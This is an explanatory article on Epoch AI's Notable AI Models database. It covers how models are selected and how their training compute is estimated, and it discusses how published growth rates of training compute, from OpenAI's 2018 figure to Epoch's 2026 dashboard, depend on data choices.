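# Epoch AI's Notable AI Models database and the compute trends drawn from it

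## What the database contains and how models are chosen

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that uses data to track the development of AI. It keeps a public database of machine learning models dating back to 1950. Each entry records who built a model, when it appeared and, as far as can be determined, how much computation, data and money its training took. According to Epoch AI, users of the database include The Economist, Our World in Data and the Brookings Institution. The database's best-known use is measuring how fast the computation used to train AI models is growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, reports growth of 5× per year since 2020 for the leading language models. Such figures depend first on which models are included.

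### Units and growth rates

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. The database measures training compute in total FLOP, whereas FLOP/s is a measure of speed. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the boom in deep learning, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3 × 10^23. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, a billion times as much as AlexNet.

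Training compute means the FLOP of the final training run. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) note in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that developers often train a system several times to settle its design, but papers often omit those runs. The database therefore leaves them out, so developing a model takes more compute than its entry shows. The total includes both pre-training, the first general training on a large body of data, and the later training that shapes a model's reasoning and behaviour.

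Two measures of growth recur in this literature. The growth factor is the number by which training compute multiplies each year. The doubling time is the number of months it takes to double, and one follows from the other:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

At 5× per year, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. The annual growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months, so a doubling time of 3.4 months is about 11.5× per year, and one of 21 months is only about 1.5×. Some authors count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and 5× per year is 0.7 orders of magnitude per year. Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Growth of 4× per year means doubling every 6.0 months, less than a month slower than at 5×, but after five years compute has grown 1,024× at 4× per year and 3,125× at 5× per year.

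### From 15 systems to 3,731

The record begins with OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez took 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. To qualify, a result had to be relatively well known, use a lot of compute for its time, and come with enough information for an estimate. The compute requirement excluded some important work. An appendix lists recent results that needed little compute and were left out of the trend, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In OpenAI's unit, a day of computing at 10^15 FLOP/s, training that paper's model took 0.089, while Google's neural translation system of the same period took 79, nearly 900 times as much.

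In 2021, Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón collected the parameter counts of 139 machine learning systems, which they presented in Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. Parameters are the adjustable values that a model learns. The three read hundreds of papers to compile the collection and offered $5 for every mistake found or system added. They acknowledged favouring academic papers over commercial systems, English over other languages, and vision, language and games over speech or self-driving. They were also more likely to include papers that stated a parameter count, especially those that tested how large a model could be, and systems they "personally found interesting or impressive".

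Once training compute was added, the collection was called *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning*, and it supplied the 123 "milestone" models of the 2022 paper. A milestone model had to improve on the state of the art and meet another criterion, such as 1,000 citations or historical importance. These criteria are hard to apply to new work, so Sevilla and colleagues selected models from 2020 onward subjectively, and this is the part of the record that forecasters look at first.

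In October 2023, Rahman, Sevilla Molina and colleagues (2023) announced a large expansion of the database in *Announcing Epoch's newly expanded Parameters, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning*. It then held over 700 notable models, and Epoch AI had added 240 language models and 170 compute estimates in six months. In June 2024, Epoch AI relaunched the data on a new site as two datasets, which it described as containing over 800 notable models and over 180 large-scale ones. The documentation covered only notable models until July 2025, when, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its scope widened to every model Epoch had recorded, including those that staff had gathered for other studies, such as studies of AI in biology. Much of the apparent growth from 800 models to more than 3,000 comes from this change in scope.

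### What an entry holds

Epoch AI's *Records*, the documentation page that defines the fields, listed 3,731 models in late November 2026. Almost all have a date, an organisation and a domain such as language or vision. Figures that describe training are missing much more often: 2,377 models (64%) have a parameter count, 1,429 (38%) a training compute value, 558 (15%) a training time and 225 (6%) a cost.

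Epoch's example entry is Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The entry lists 70 billion parameters, Nvidia A100 chips, 1,728 hours of training and a compute cost of about $1.1 million in 2023 dollars. A free-text field gives the reasoning behind the compute estimate, and a label rates Epoch's confidence in the numbers. Few entries are this complete, and Epoch chose Llama 2 because it is unusually well documented.

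Compute values are not missing at random, because some of the most prominent developers disclose too little for an estimate. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) gives Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora as examples. Compute values are available for a larger share of notable models than of the database as a whole. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models for 2023, of which 44 had a compute value. That count treats a model and its later refinements as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which was developed from V3, count once.

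### How models are found, and which ones are missing

Staff find candidate models in literature reviews, histories of the field, conference proceedings, other people's datasets and announcements from the main laboratories. Epoch AI also runs a weekly automated Google search for new releases. To find the largest models, staff have also checked benchmark leaderboards, scanned repositories such as Hugging Face and searched the news in fifteen languages besides English.

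Prominent releases usually enter the database within days, but less prominent ones can take months. According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, staff may also enter a model first and estimate its compute later. The most recent data is therefore always the least complete, which makes it hard to tell whether growth has just sped up or slowed down. The number of notable models per year with a compute value has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI does not know how much of this decline is due to delay, and delay explains all of it only in its most aggressive projection.

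Coverage also varies by period and domain. *Inclusion*, Epoch AI's page of selection rules, breaks down the 3,545 models in the database on 13 June 2026. Language models from 2018 onward numbered 1,801, just over half of the total, compared with 131 from 2010 to 2018. There were 536 vision models from 2018 onward and 152 from the earlier period. Only 215 models dated from before 2010, and Epoch gathered these mostly from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search. Epoch expects coverage of specialised fields such as audio generation to be worse in every period. A trend across "all models" therefore reflects a changing mix of domains, in which language has come to dominate.

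### Inclusion and notability

The database includes a model only if reliable documentation shows that it exists and matters to machine learning. The model must also learn, which rules out algorithms with fixed instructions, and someone must actually have trained it.

The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, an early neural learning system built by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is included although it has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that the machine existed. Minsky's thesis on the theory of such systems is excluded because it contains no trained model, though Epoch AI acknowledges its historical importance. DeepMind's *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, about a system that learned to play video games, clearly qualifies. *Scaling scaling laws with board games* does not, because its trained models are small, little cited and not meant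 to beat any record, so they meet no criterion of notability. That exclusion fits the period when the documentation covered only notable models, whereas today a model can have an entry without being notable.

A model counts as notable if it meets any one of six criteria, which include having more than 5,000 citations or more than one million monthly active users. The cost criterion requires training compute worth over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. The threshold therefore stays at $1 million until some model costs more than $100 million. A $500 million model would raise it to $5 million, and Llama 2-70B would qualify under the $1 million threshold but not the $5 million one. The cost criterion also selects models by their compute, which is the quantity whose growth the database is used to measure.

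State-of-the-art performance is the criterion that requires the most judgment. Epoch AI looks for good reason to believe that a model was the best in existence at a task of real interest. The usual evidence is a result on a recognised benchmark, which is one that has at least 100 citations, has at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or is a key result of a peer-reviewed publication. Staff can accept other evidence, as they did for GraphCast, a weather model whose developers compared it with rivals on a weather database that is not itself a benchmark.

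Historical significance covers models that influenced later work even though other methods performed better, such as some early neural networks. The sixth criterion, staff discretion, covers models that seem as notable as the rest but meet none of the other criteria. Epoch's example is a model that is unusually cheap for its performance.

When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch prefers the version that used the most compute. This keeps a single family from filling the chart, but it also biases the database towards the most compute-intensive models in each family.

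### Notable, frontier and large-scale models

Users can download the whole database or one of three subsets. The subsets overlap, and their definitions have changed over the years.

| Subset | Rule in late November 2026 | Models | Other rules in Epoch's publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Passes the three inclusion tests | 3,731 | Documentation limited to notable models until July 2025 |
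| Notable | Meets at least one of six criteria | 1,128 | 1,000 citations instead of 5,000 |
| Frontier | Among the top 5 by training compute at release | 138 | Top 10 |
| Large-scale | Over 10^23 FLOP, known or possible | 521 | In 2022, far above the average of its time |

The frontier threshold rises over time because Epoch ranks each model against everything released up to that model's release date. A model stays in the frontier subset even after later ones overtake it. The large-scale threshold is fixed at 10^23 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-3. GPT-3 met both thresholds in 2020. A new model with the same compute would still be large-scale, but it would be far from the frontier, with less than a thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

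Large models are not always notable. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and considered only 156 of them notable. Someone who uses only the notable subset to count models above a regulatory threshold could miss half of them or more.

The 2022 paper defined "large-scale" differently. Sevilla and colleagues compared each model with others from around the same date and called it large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above their average. They chose this cut-off to match the models they had already picked out by eye as large. In the 2024 report *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Epoch AI replaced this approach with the ten largest models at any time, reasoning that the simpler rule was less sensitive to outliers. Epoch AI still gave the top 10 as the rule on the database's main page when the total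 had passed 3,500, and in the documentation overview, *Data on AI Models* (2025), in June 2026. The main page had changed to the top 5 by the time the total passed 3,700.

Epoch AI is less consistent about the citation threshold. Its *Epoch Database Guide*, which dates from 2023 and 2024, set the threshold at 1,000. The current inclusion rules require 5,000, but the main page still gives 1,000. A paper with 2,000 citations and no other distinction would therefore meet the main page's threshold but not the current rules. The main page also defines notability twice, once with the cost criterion and once without it. Epoch AI gives different sizes for the database on different pages, including "3,200+" in a summary file.

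These discrepancies don't matter to most readers, but they can prevent someone from reproducing a growth rate. Epoch updates the downloadable files daily, and staff fill in and correct old entries as well as adding new ones. Anyone using the data should record the download date and the subset used, and preferably keep a copy of the file. Filtering on the file's notability and frontier fields is also safer than rebuilding the subsets from the website's definitions.

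## How the training compute of one model is estimated

According to Epoch AI's documentation on estimation, staff enter the developer's published figure for training compute if one exists. Otherwise they count the operations that training required or, if they lack the details for that, estimate compute from the hardware used. For models whose developers disclose very little, they may infer compute from benchmark scores.

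Epoch may need to convert even a figure that a developer reports. Some developers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, but Epoch counts it as two, as chipmakers do when they state a chip's speed. Epoch does not adjust for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although chips perform 16-bit operations much faster.

### Counting operations

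For most language models, the count reduces to a short formula:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

An example here is a token, meaning a word or part of a word, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. The 6 is the total FLOP per parameter for each token in the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, the model produces an output by multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the error. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is used in the calculations for the layer before it. Each of these two calculations takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter.

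The 2:1 ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute is an approximation. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla, writing for Epoch AI, found ratios from 1:1 to 3:1 in small test networks. At those extremes, the factor of 6 would become 4 or 8. The first layer has no earlier layer to pass an error back to, so a network with nearly all its parameters there has a ratio near 1:1. Updating the parameters after every few examples adds work and can raise the ratio to 3:1. Deep networks trained in large batches, the norm today, have ratios close to 2:1.

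Larger errors arise when a model does not use each parameter once per token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so only the active parameters count. If such a model uses 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training takes a tenth of the compute that the formula gives for its full size. Word embeddings, the tables in which a model looks up a list of numbers for each token, need no arithmetic. The original Transformer had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, for which the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch's layer-by-layer count is 7.0 × 10^18, mainly because 62 million of the parameters are in embedding tables. OpenAI's 2018 figure for the Transformer paper's model comes to 7.7 × 10^18.

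Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, use each parameter many times, so staff have to count their operations layer by layer. The documentation's formula for a convolutional layer is wrong because it multiplies by the image's area twice, instead of by the image's area and the filter's area. The correct formula is in a table in Epoch AI's earlier guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, but one of that guide's worked examples uses the wrong version. With the example's 400 × 400 images and 5 × 5 filters, the mistake inflates the layer's estimated compute 6,400-fold, from 1.6 × 10^8 to 1.0 × 10^12 FLOP per image.

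### Working from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed depends on the chip and the number format. Utilization is the share of peak speed a training run achieves, typically 30–50% in large runs. Chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. It did not give the number format. Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers, reasoning that a large company would by then have used the faster format, and took the V100's peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s. It also had to assume a utilization, and chose 30%:

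2,500 days × 86,400 s/day × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 40% utilization, the ImageGPT estimate would be 1.1 × 10^22. A wrong guess about the number format would change it more. The V100 reaches its 16-bit peak only on its tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices, and not every program can use them fully. Epoch had the same uncertainty about MedBERT, a medical language model trained on a single V100 for a week, and estimated that it could change the result by a factor of four. Dividing ImageGPT's estimate by four would give 2.0 × 10^21.

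Published utilization rates vary widely. The guide cites 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model. At LaMDA's rate, the same chips would do 2.3 times as much work in the same time. When calculating utilization, some developers count every operation the chips performed, while others count only those that contributed to the model. Epoch records both and prefers the narrower definition.

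Llama 2-70B allows a comparison of the two methods. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, reports 1,720,320 hours of computing on A100 chips. The notes in Epoch AI's entry combine this with a peak of 311.84 × 10^12 FLOP/s and 40% utilization:

1,720,320 h × 3,600 s/h × 311.84 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The model has 70 billion parameters and trained once on 2 trillion tokens, so counting operations gives:

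6 × 70 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The results differ by 9% and would be equal at a utilization of 43%. Meta's paper also gives a total of 3.3 million chip-hours for four sizes of the model. Using that total for the 70B version by mistake would nearly double its estimate.

For the few models in the guide where both methods could be applied, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Epoch prefers counting because utilization is hard to know from outside. Developers also often leave out the information that the hardware method needs. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), an independent study that reuses Epoch's data, had both the training time and the number of chips for only 131 of 897 models. For another 103, it calculated the chip-hours from the compute value, so they cannot be used to check that value.

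### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so Epoch uses a model's scores to estimate its training compute when the developer has not disclosed it. Staff first collect scores on tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, for models whose compute they know. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute and use it to find the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. They then take the median of the estimates from all benchmarks with a score, and adjust it if they know something about the developer's chips or budget.

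Training methods improve, so a recent model can match an older one's benchmark score with less compute, and the curve will then overestimate the recent model's compute. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It gave no benchmark-based figure for Google's later Gemini 2.0 Pro because it expected the figure to be too high. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores depend partly on extra computation they do while answering.

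To test the method, Epoch AI took models whose compute was known, hid each one's figure in turn, and estimated it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen2 was 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the true 3.0 × 10^24, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Because the test could only use models with known compute, errors may be larger for models from secretive developers.

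Researchers studying how compute affects benchmark scores must leave out compute estimates that were derived from those scores. A model that scores 80% is assigned the compute that the curve gives for 80%, so it will appear to confirm the curve no matter how much compute its developer used. Users can filter out these estimates with the database's field for estimation method.

### Confidence labels

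Since June 2024, Epoch AI has defined each label by a 90% interval. The true value should lie within a factor of about 3 of a "Confident" estimate, 10 of a "Likely" one and 31 of a "Speculative" one. A Speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP therefore covers a range from 3.2 × 10^23, about the training compute of GPT-3, to 3.1 × 10^26, more than half that of Grok 4.

Each entry has one confidence label for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, set by the most uncertain of the three. That is usually compute, but if a model had a published compute figure and a guessed parameter count, the label would reflect the uncertainty of the guess. An estimate that assumes a utilization can still be labeled Confident, because the usual range of utilization is narrow. MedBERT is labeled Likely because its number format is unknown. The documentation's example of a Speculative entry is GPT-4, OpenAI's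 2023 model.

### Models whose developers disclose little

Epoch AI also publishes a list of 33 models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, though it has little evidence for many of them. It names 22 more that it thinks fell below the threshold, but it cannot rule out that they reached it.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
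|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Secondhand reports about hardware and training time |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores and a remark about cost |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Remarks about cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |

The list labels the GPT-4 compute estimate "low-precision", one step above the "Speculative" label it has in the documentation. Epoch still uses the estimate as a unit for measuring data center capacity. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated how many such runs the data center could complete in a month. If GPT-4 took ten times the estimated compute, which the Speculative label allows, the data center could complete about two.

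Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *AI and Compute* and is now chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "cost a few $10M's to train" and declined to be more exact. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces a note about Claude 3.7 Sonnet by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Anthropic had told Mollick that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. Epoch derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP from comments like these, and its estimate is close to the geometric mean of those two bounds.

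Converting a cost into compute requires further assumptions about the hardware, its hourly price and its utilization. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, which peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and with 40% utilization, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. "A few tens of millions" could mean $20 million or $50 million, which would buy 1.4 × 10^25 or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP under the same assumptions. Uncertainty about the price and utilization widens this range.

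The estimate for Claude Opus 4 involves more guesswork. Epoch started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supposed that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of it, and reasoned that Opus 4, as a larger model, took more compute than 3.5 Sonnet. It estimated a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The list gives no figure for Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Epoch placed it above the threshold because viewers preferred its output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had more computing resources.

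Different kinds of evidence can also conflict. The list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, based on benchmark scores. Epoch AI's separate study of OpenAI's spending estimated that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the low end of both ranges, at 30% utilization, gives 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Middle values at 40% utilization give 2.6 × 10^26, four times the benchmark figure. Epoch considered its evidence on cluster size and training duration better than its evidence on total FLOP.

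In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, and developers may have completed larger runs since then without disclosing enough for an estimate.

### What the figure leaves out

All these methods estimate the compute used in the final training run, which is a small part of a developer's compute spending on research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared the two for OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies disclosed their research and development compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched a year of that spending with the models released over a year starting one quarter later. They took most models' FLOP from Epoch's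 database and converted it to dollars, assuming $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 15–35% utilization for pre-training. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from these ranges.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (H2 2024 to H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

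The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Epoch took the OpenAI total from press reports of documents for investors, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research. If it had assumed three, the total would have been $6 billion and the share 8%.

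These are shares of spending, and final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. Denain and Wu also give inconsistent figures for the utilization of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts: 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Final runs still accounted for less than a quarter of the spending at all three companies, so multiplying a model's training cost by four or even ten may better estimate its development cost.

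Epoch's documentation is somewhat unclear about how post-training compute counts toward the total. It defines the training compute field as covering both pre-training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but its guidance on estimation puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column. The ambiguity mattered less when pre-training made up 90–99% of the total. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model, reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

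Developers also use large models to train smaller ones, either by having the large model write training text (synthetic data) or by training the small one to imitate its outputs, which is called distillation. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI states that its totals exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating text with GPT-4o amounted to about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, an unusually high share. Training the larger model can take far more compute. DistilBERT, distilled from Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but it could not have existed without BERT. By March 2026, according to DataHub, a site that mirrors Epoch's files, the frontier file had a separate column for compute spent on distillation or synthetic data, so users can add that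 compute to the total where Epoch has filled it in.

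## How growth rates are fitted, and what they have shown

To measure growth, Epoch AI plots the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fits a straight line. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this plot, and the slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. A slope of 0.7 means that compute grows by 10^0.7, or 5×, per year. Published growth rates differ mostly because analysts choose different models and years.

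### From a set of models to a growth rate

To estimate how fast compute has grown in notable models since 2010, Epoch AI dropped the models without a date or a compute value and ran a regression on the remaining 428, the newest from September 2025. The results table gives growth of 4.7× per year, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×, although the text introducing the chart says 4.4×. Release date accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, and models released close together can still differ widely. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and the audio model MultiBand Diffusion came out two days apart in November 2023, but GPT-4 Turbo took about 850,000 times as much compute.

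Most of Epoch's trend studies calculate the confidence interval by resampling. A program draws models at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until it has a sample as large as the original. It fits a new line to that sample and repeats the process 1,000 times. If a few models determine the slope, it will vary widely from sample to sample, which widens the interval. Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates. With few models, the interval can be too wide to be useful. For 13 game-playing systems, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 4.5 months, but the interval was wide enough to include a decline in compute.

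Analysts can also test whether the growth rate changed. They compare the straight line with two lines that meet at a kink, or with two lines that have a jump between them. The more flexible shapes always fit at least as closely, so analysts use a score such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra parameter. They prefer the shape with the lower score, and usually treat a gap of more than 10 as strong evidence for it.

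### The estimates of 2018 to 2022

OpenAI reported in 2018 that training compute had grown 300,000× since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Growth of 300,000× takes 18.2 doublings. AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the models named in the title of OpenAI's chart, came out 61 months apart, which gives 3.3 months per doubling.

OpenAI's trend soon stopped holding. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) counted about ten doublings in the compute of the largest training runs between 2015 and 2018, but less than one between 2018 and 2021. By 2021, a model on the trend line would have needed roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3.

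With 123 models instead of 15, Sevilla and colleagues found slower growth than OpenAI had. They divided the record into three trends:

| Models | Period | Number | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) | 1.5× |
| Regular-scale | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) | 4.3× |
| Large-scale | Late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | 2.3× |

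Growth before 2010 roughly matched Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth after 2010 was faster, whether or not the large-scale models are separated out. A single fit to all 98 models from 2010 to 2022 gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, and starting the fit in 2012, the year of AlexNet, gives 5.7 months.

The large-scale trend is less certain, because the team set the threshold for "large-scale" to match models they had picked out by eye. When they lowered the threshold, expanding the group from 20 models to 32, the doubling time rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. But this doesn't show that large-scale models are a separate category, because a trend can be fitted to the models above any threshold, even if all the models belong to one population. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction"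 and that the slower growth of the large models might be noise. The size of the group also varies between their tables, from 16 to 20 models.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" offers two possible explanations for OpenAI's estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time. The first is that there was a single trend, which later slowed. In the paper's data, training compute doubled every 3.7 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a game-playing system of December 2017, and every 4.5 months after that. The second is that OpenAI combined two trends, so the first very large models made growth look faster than it was. The paper favors the second explanation because training compute for regular-scale models grew at about the same rate before and after 2017, and because companies had begun to spend far more on a few projects.

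The two periods are hard to compare, however. From AlexNet to 2022, the doubling time is 5.7 months, longer than in either period alone, because the two fitted lines do not meet. The first reaches 10^21 FLOP at the end of 2017, and the second starts from 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. The AlphaGo systems and a few other huge models pull up the end of the first line, which makes it steeper. Because the two rates leave out the drop between the lines, together they overstate how fast compute grew.

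### The 2024 update and the slowdown around 2018

By May 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98. Its new fits gave different rates for different groups:

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | From 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Frontier (top 10) | From 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Frontier (top 10) | From about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
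| Notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Top 10 language models | From mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

Epoch summarised these results as growth in training compute of 4–5× per year. It attributed the 9.5× for language models to catching up, since they started small in 2017 and reached the frontier of AI as a whole around the time of GPT-3. The training compute of the top models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta grew by 5.3×, 4.9× and 7.1× per year respectively, though these estimates have wide uncertainty intervals.

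The fitted growth rate depends heavily on how Epoch defines the frontier. Under the 2022 rule, which compared each model with others of its time, the same data gives 3.7× per year since 2010 instead of 5.3×. Running top groups of any size from the top 5 to the top 20 give between 5.2× and 5.4×, so Epoch's later move from the top 10 to the top 5 should have had little effect on the long-run rate.

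AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017, affect the recent rate more than the long-run one. Most of their compute went into simulating games to learn from, and Epoch treated them as outliers. Its appendix gives fits with and without them:

| Shape of the frontier fit | With both models | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| One line from 2010 | 5.3× | 5.3× |
| Kink in 2018, rate afterwards | 3.3× | 4.2× |
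| Jump in 2018, rate afterwards | 4.4× | 4.8× |

The recent growth rate could therefore be anywhere from 3.3× to 4.8× a year on nearly the same data, which compounds to between 390× and 2,500× over five years. In the main text, Epoch calls the 3.3× fit the best when the AlphaGo models are included, but the fit with a jump scores better in the appendix.

Epoch has since lowered its figures for these two models. Sevilla and colleagues report that Lyzhov found GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 2 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. In the data behind Epoch AI's fit to 428 models, the figure is 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 300 times lower. The lower figure may exclude the simulated games. With it, AlphaGo Zero falls below Google's 2016 translation system GNMT and is no longer an outlier, so repeating the 2024 analysis with newer data may give a different result.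 The doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero also lengthens to 5.8 months. From AlexNet to GNMT it is 3.5 months, so the very fast growth that OpenAI reported still holds for the period up to 2016.

Lohn (2023) found a slowdown before Epoch did, in *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn used Epoch's data on models with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute, and a line with a kink fitted far better than a straight one, with a BIC gap of 32. Lohn suggested that rising costs and diminishing returns were making companies reluctant to build ever-larger models, and noted that the gaps between the first four GPT models had lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000.

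Epoch AI found the same slowdown with its top-10 definition, but was less sure of the cause. One possibility it raised is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so developers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Frontier compute grew by 6.9× per year from 2010 to June 2020, then slowed to about 4× per year, which is still exponential growth, with compute doubling every six months.

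### The current figure

On its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI bases its estimate of 5× growth per year since 2020 on the top 5 language models at any time, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The central estimate matches the 2024 one for top language models, but the interval is about half as wide.

The dashboard also lists the total increase since 2020 as about 10,000×. At 5× per year, that increase takes 5.7 years, from the start of 2020 to about September 2025. By November 2026, the same rate would have produced an increase of about 60,000×. The 10,000× figure therefore seems to describe growth up to the second half of 2025, soon after Grok 4's release, and is weak evidence about 2026.

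### Selection effects

Epoch's cost criterion for notable models partly selects for high compute, which can bias the fitted growth rate. Almost no model cost $1 million to train in the early 2010s, so the criterion adds few or no models from those years. In later years it adds only high-compute models, which raises the end of the fitted line and makes it steeper. If a fit covers 15 years, with models spread evenly over time, and the criterion triples the typical compute of models from the last five years, the fitted rate rises by about 10%, from 4.1× to 4.5× per year.

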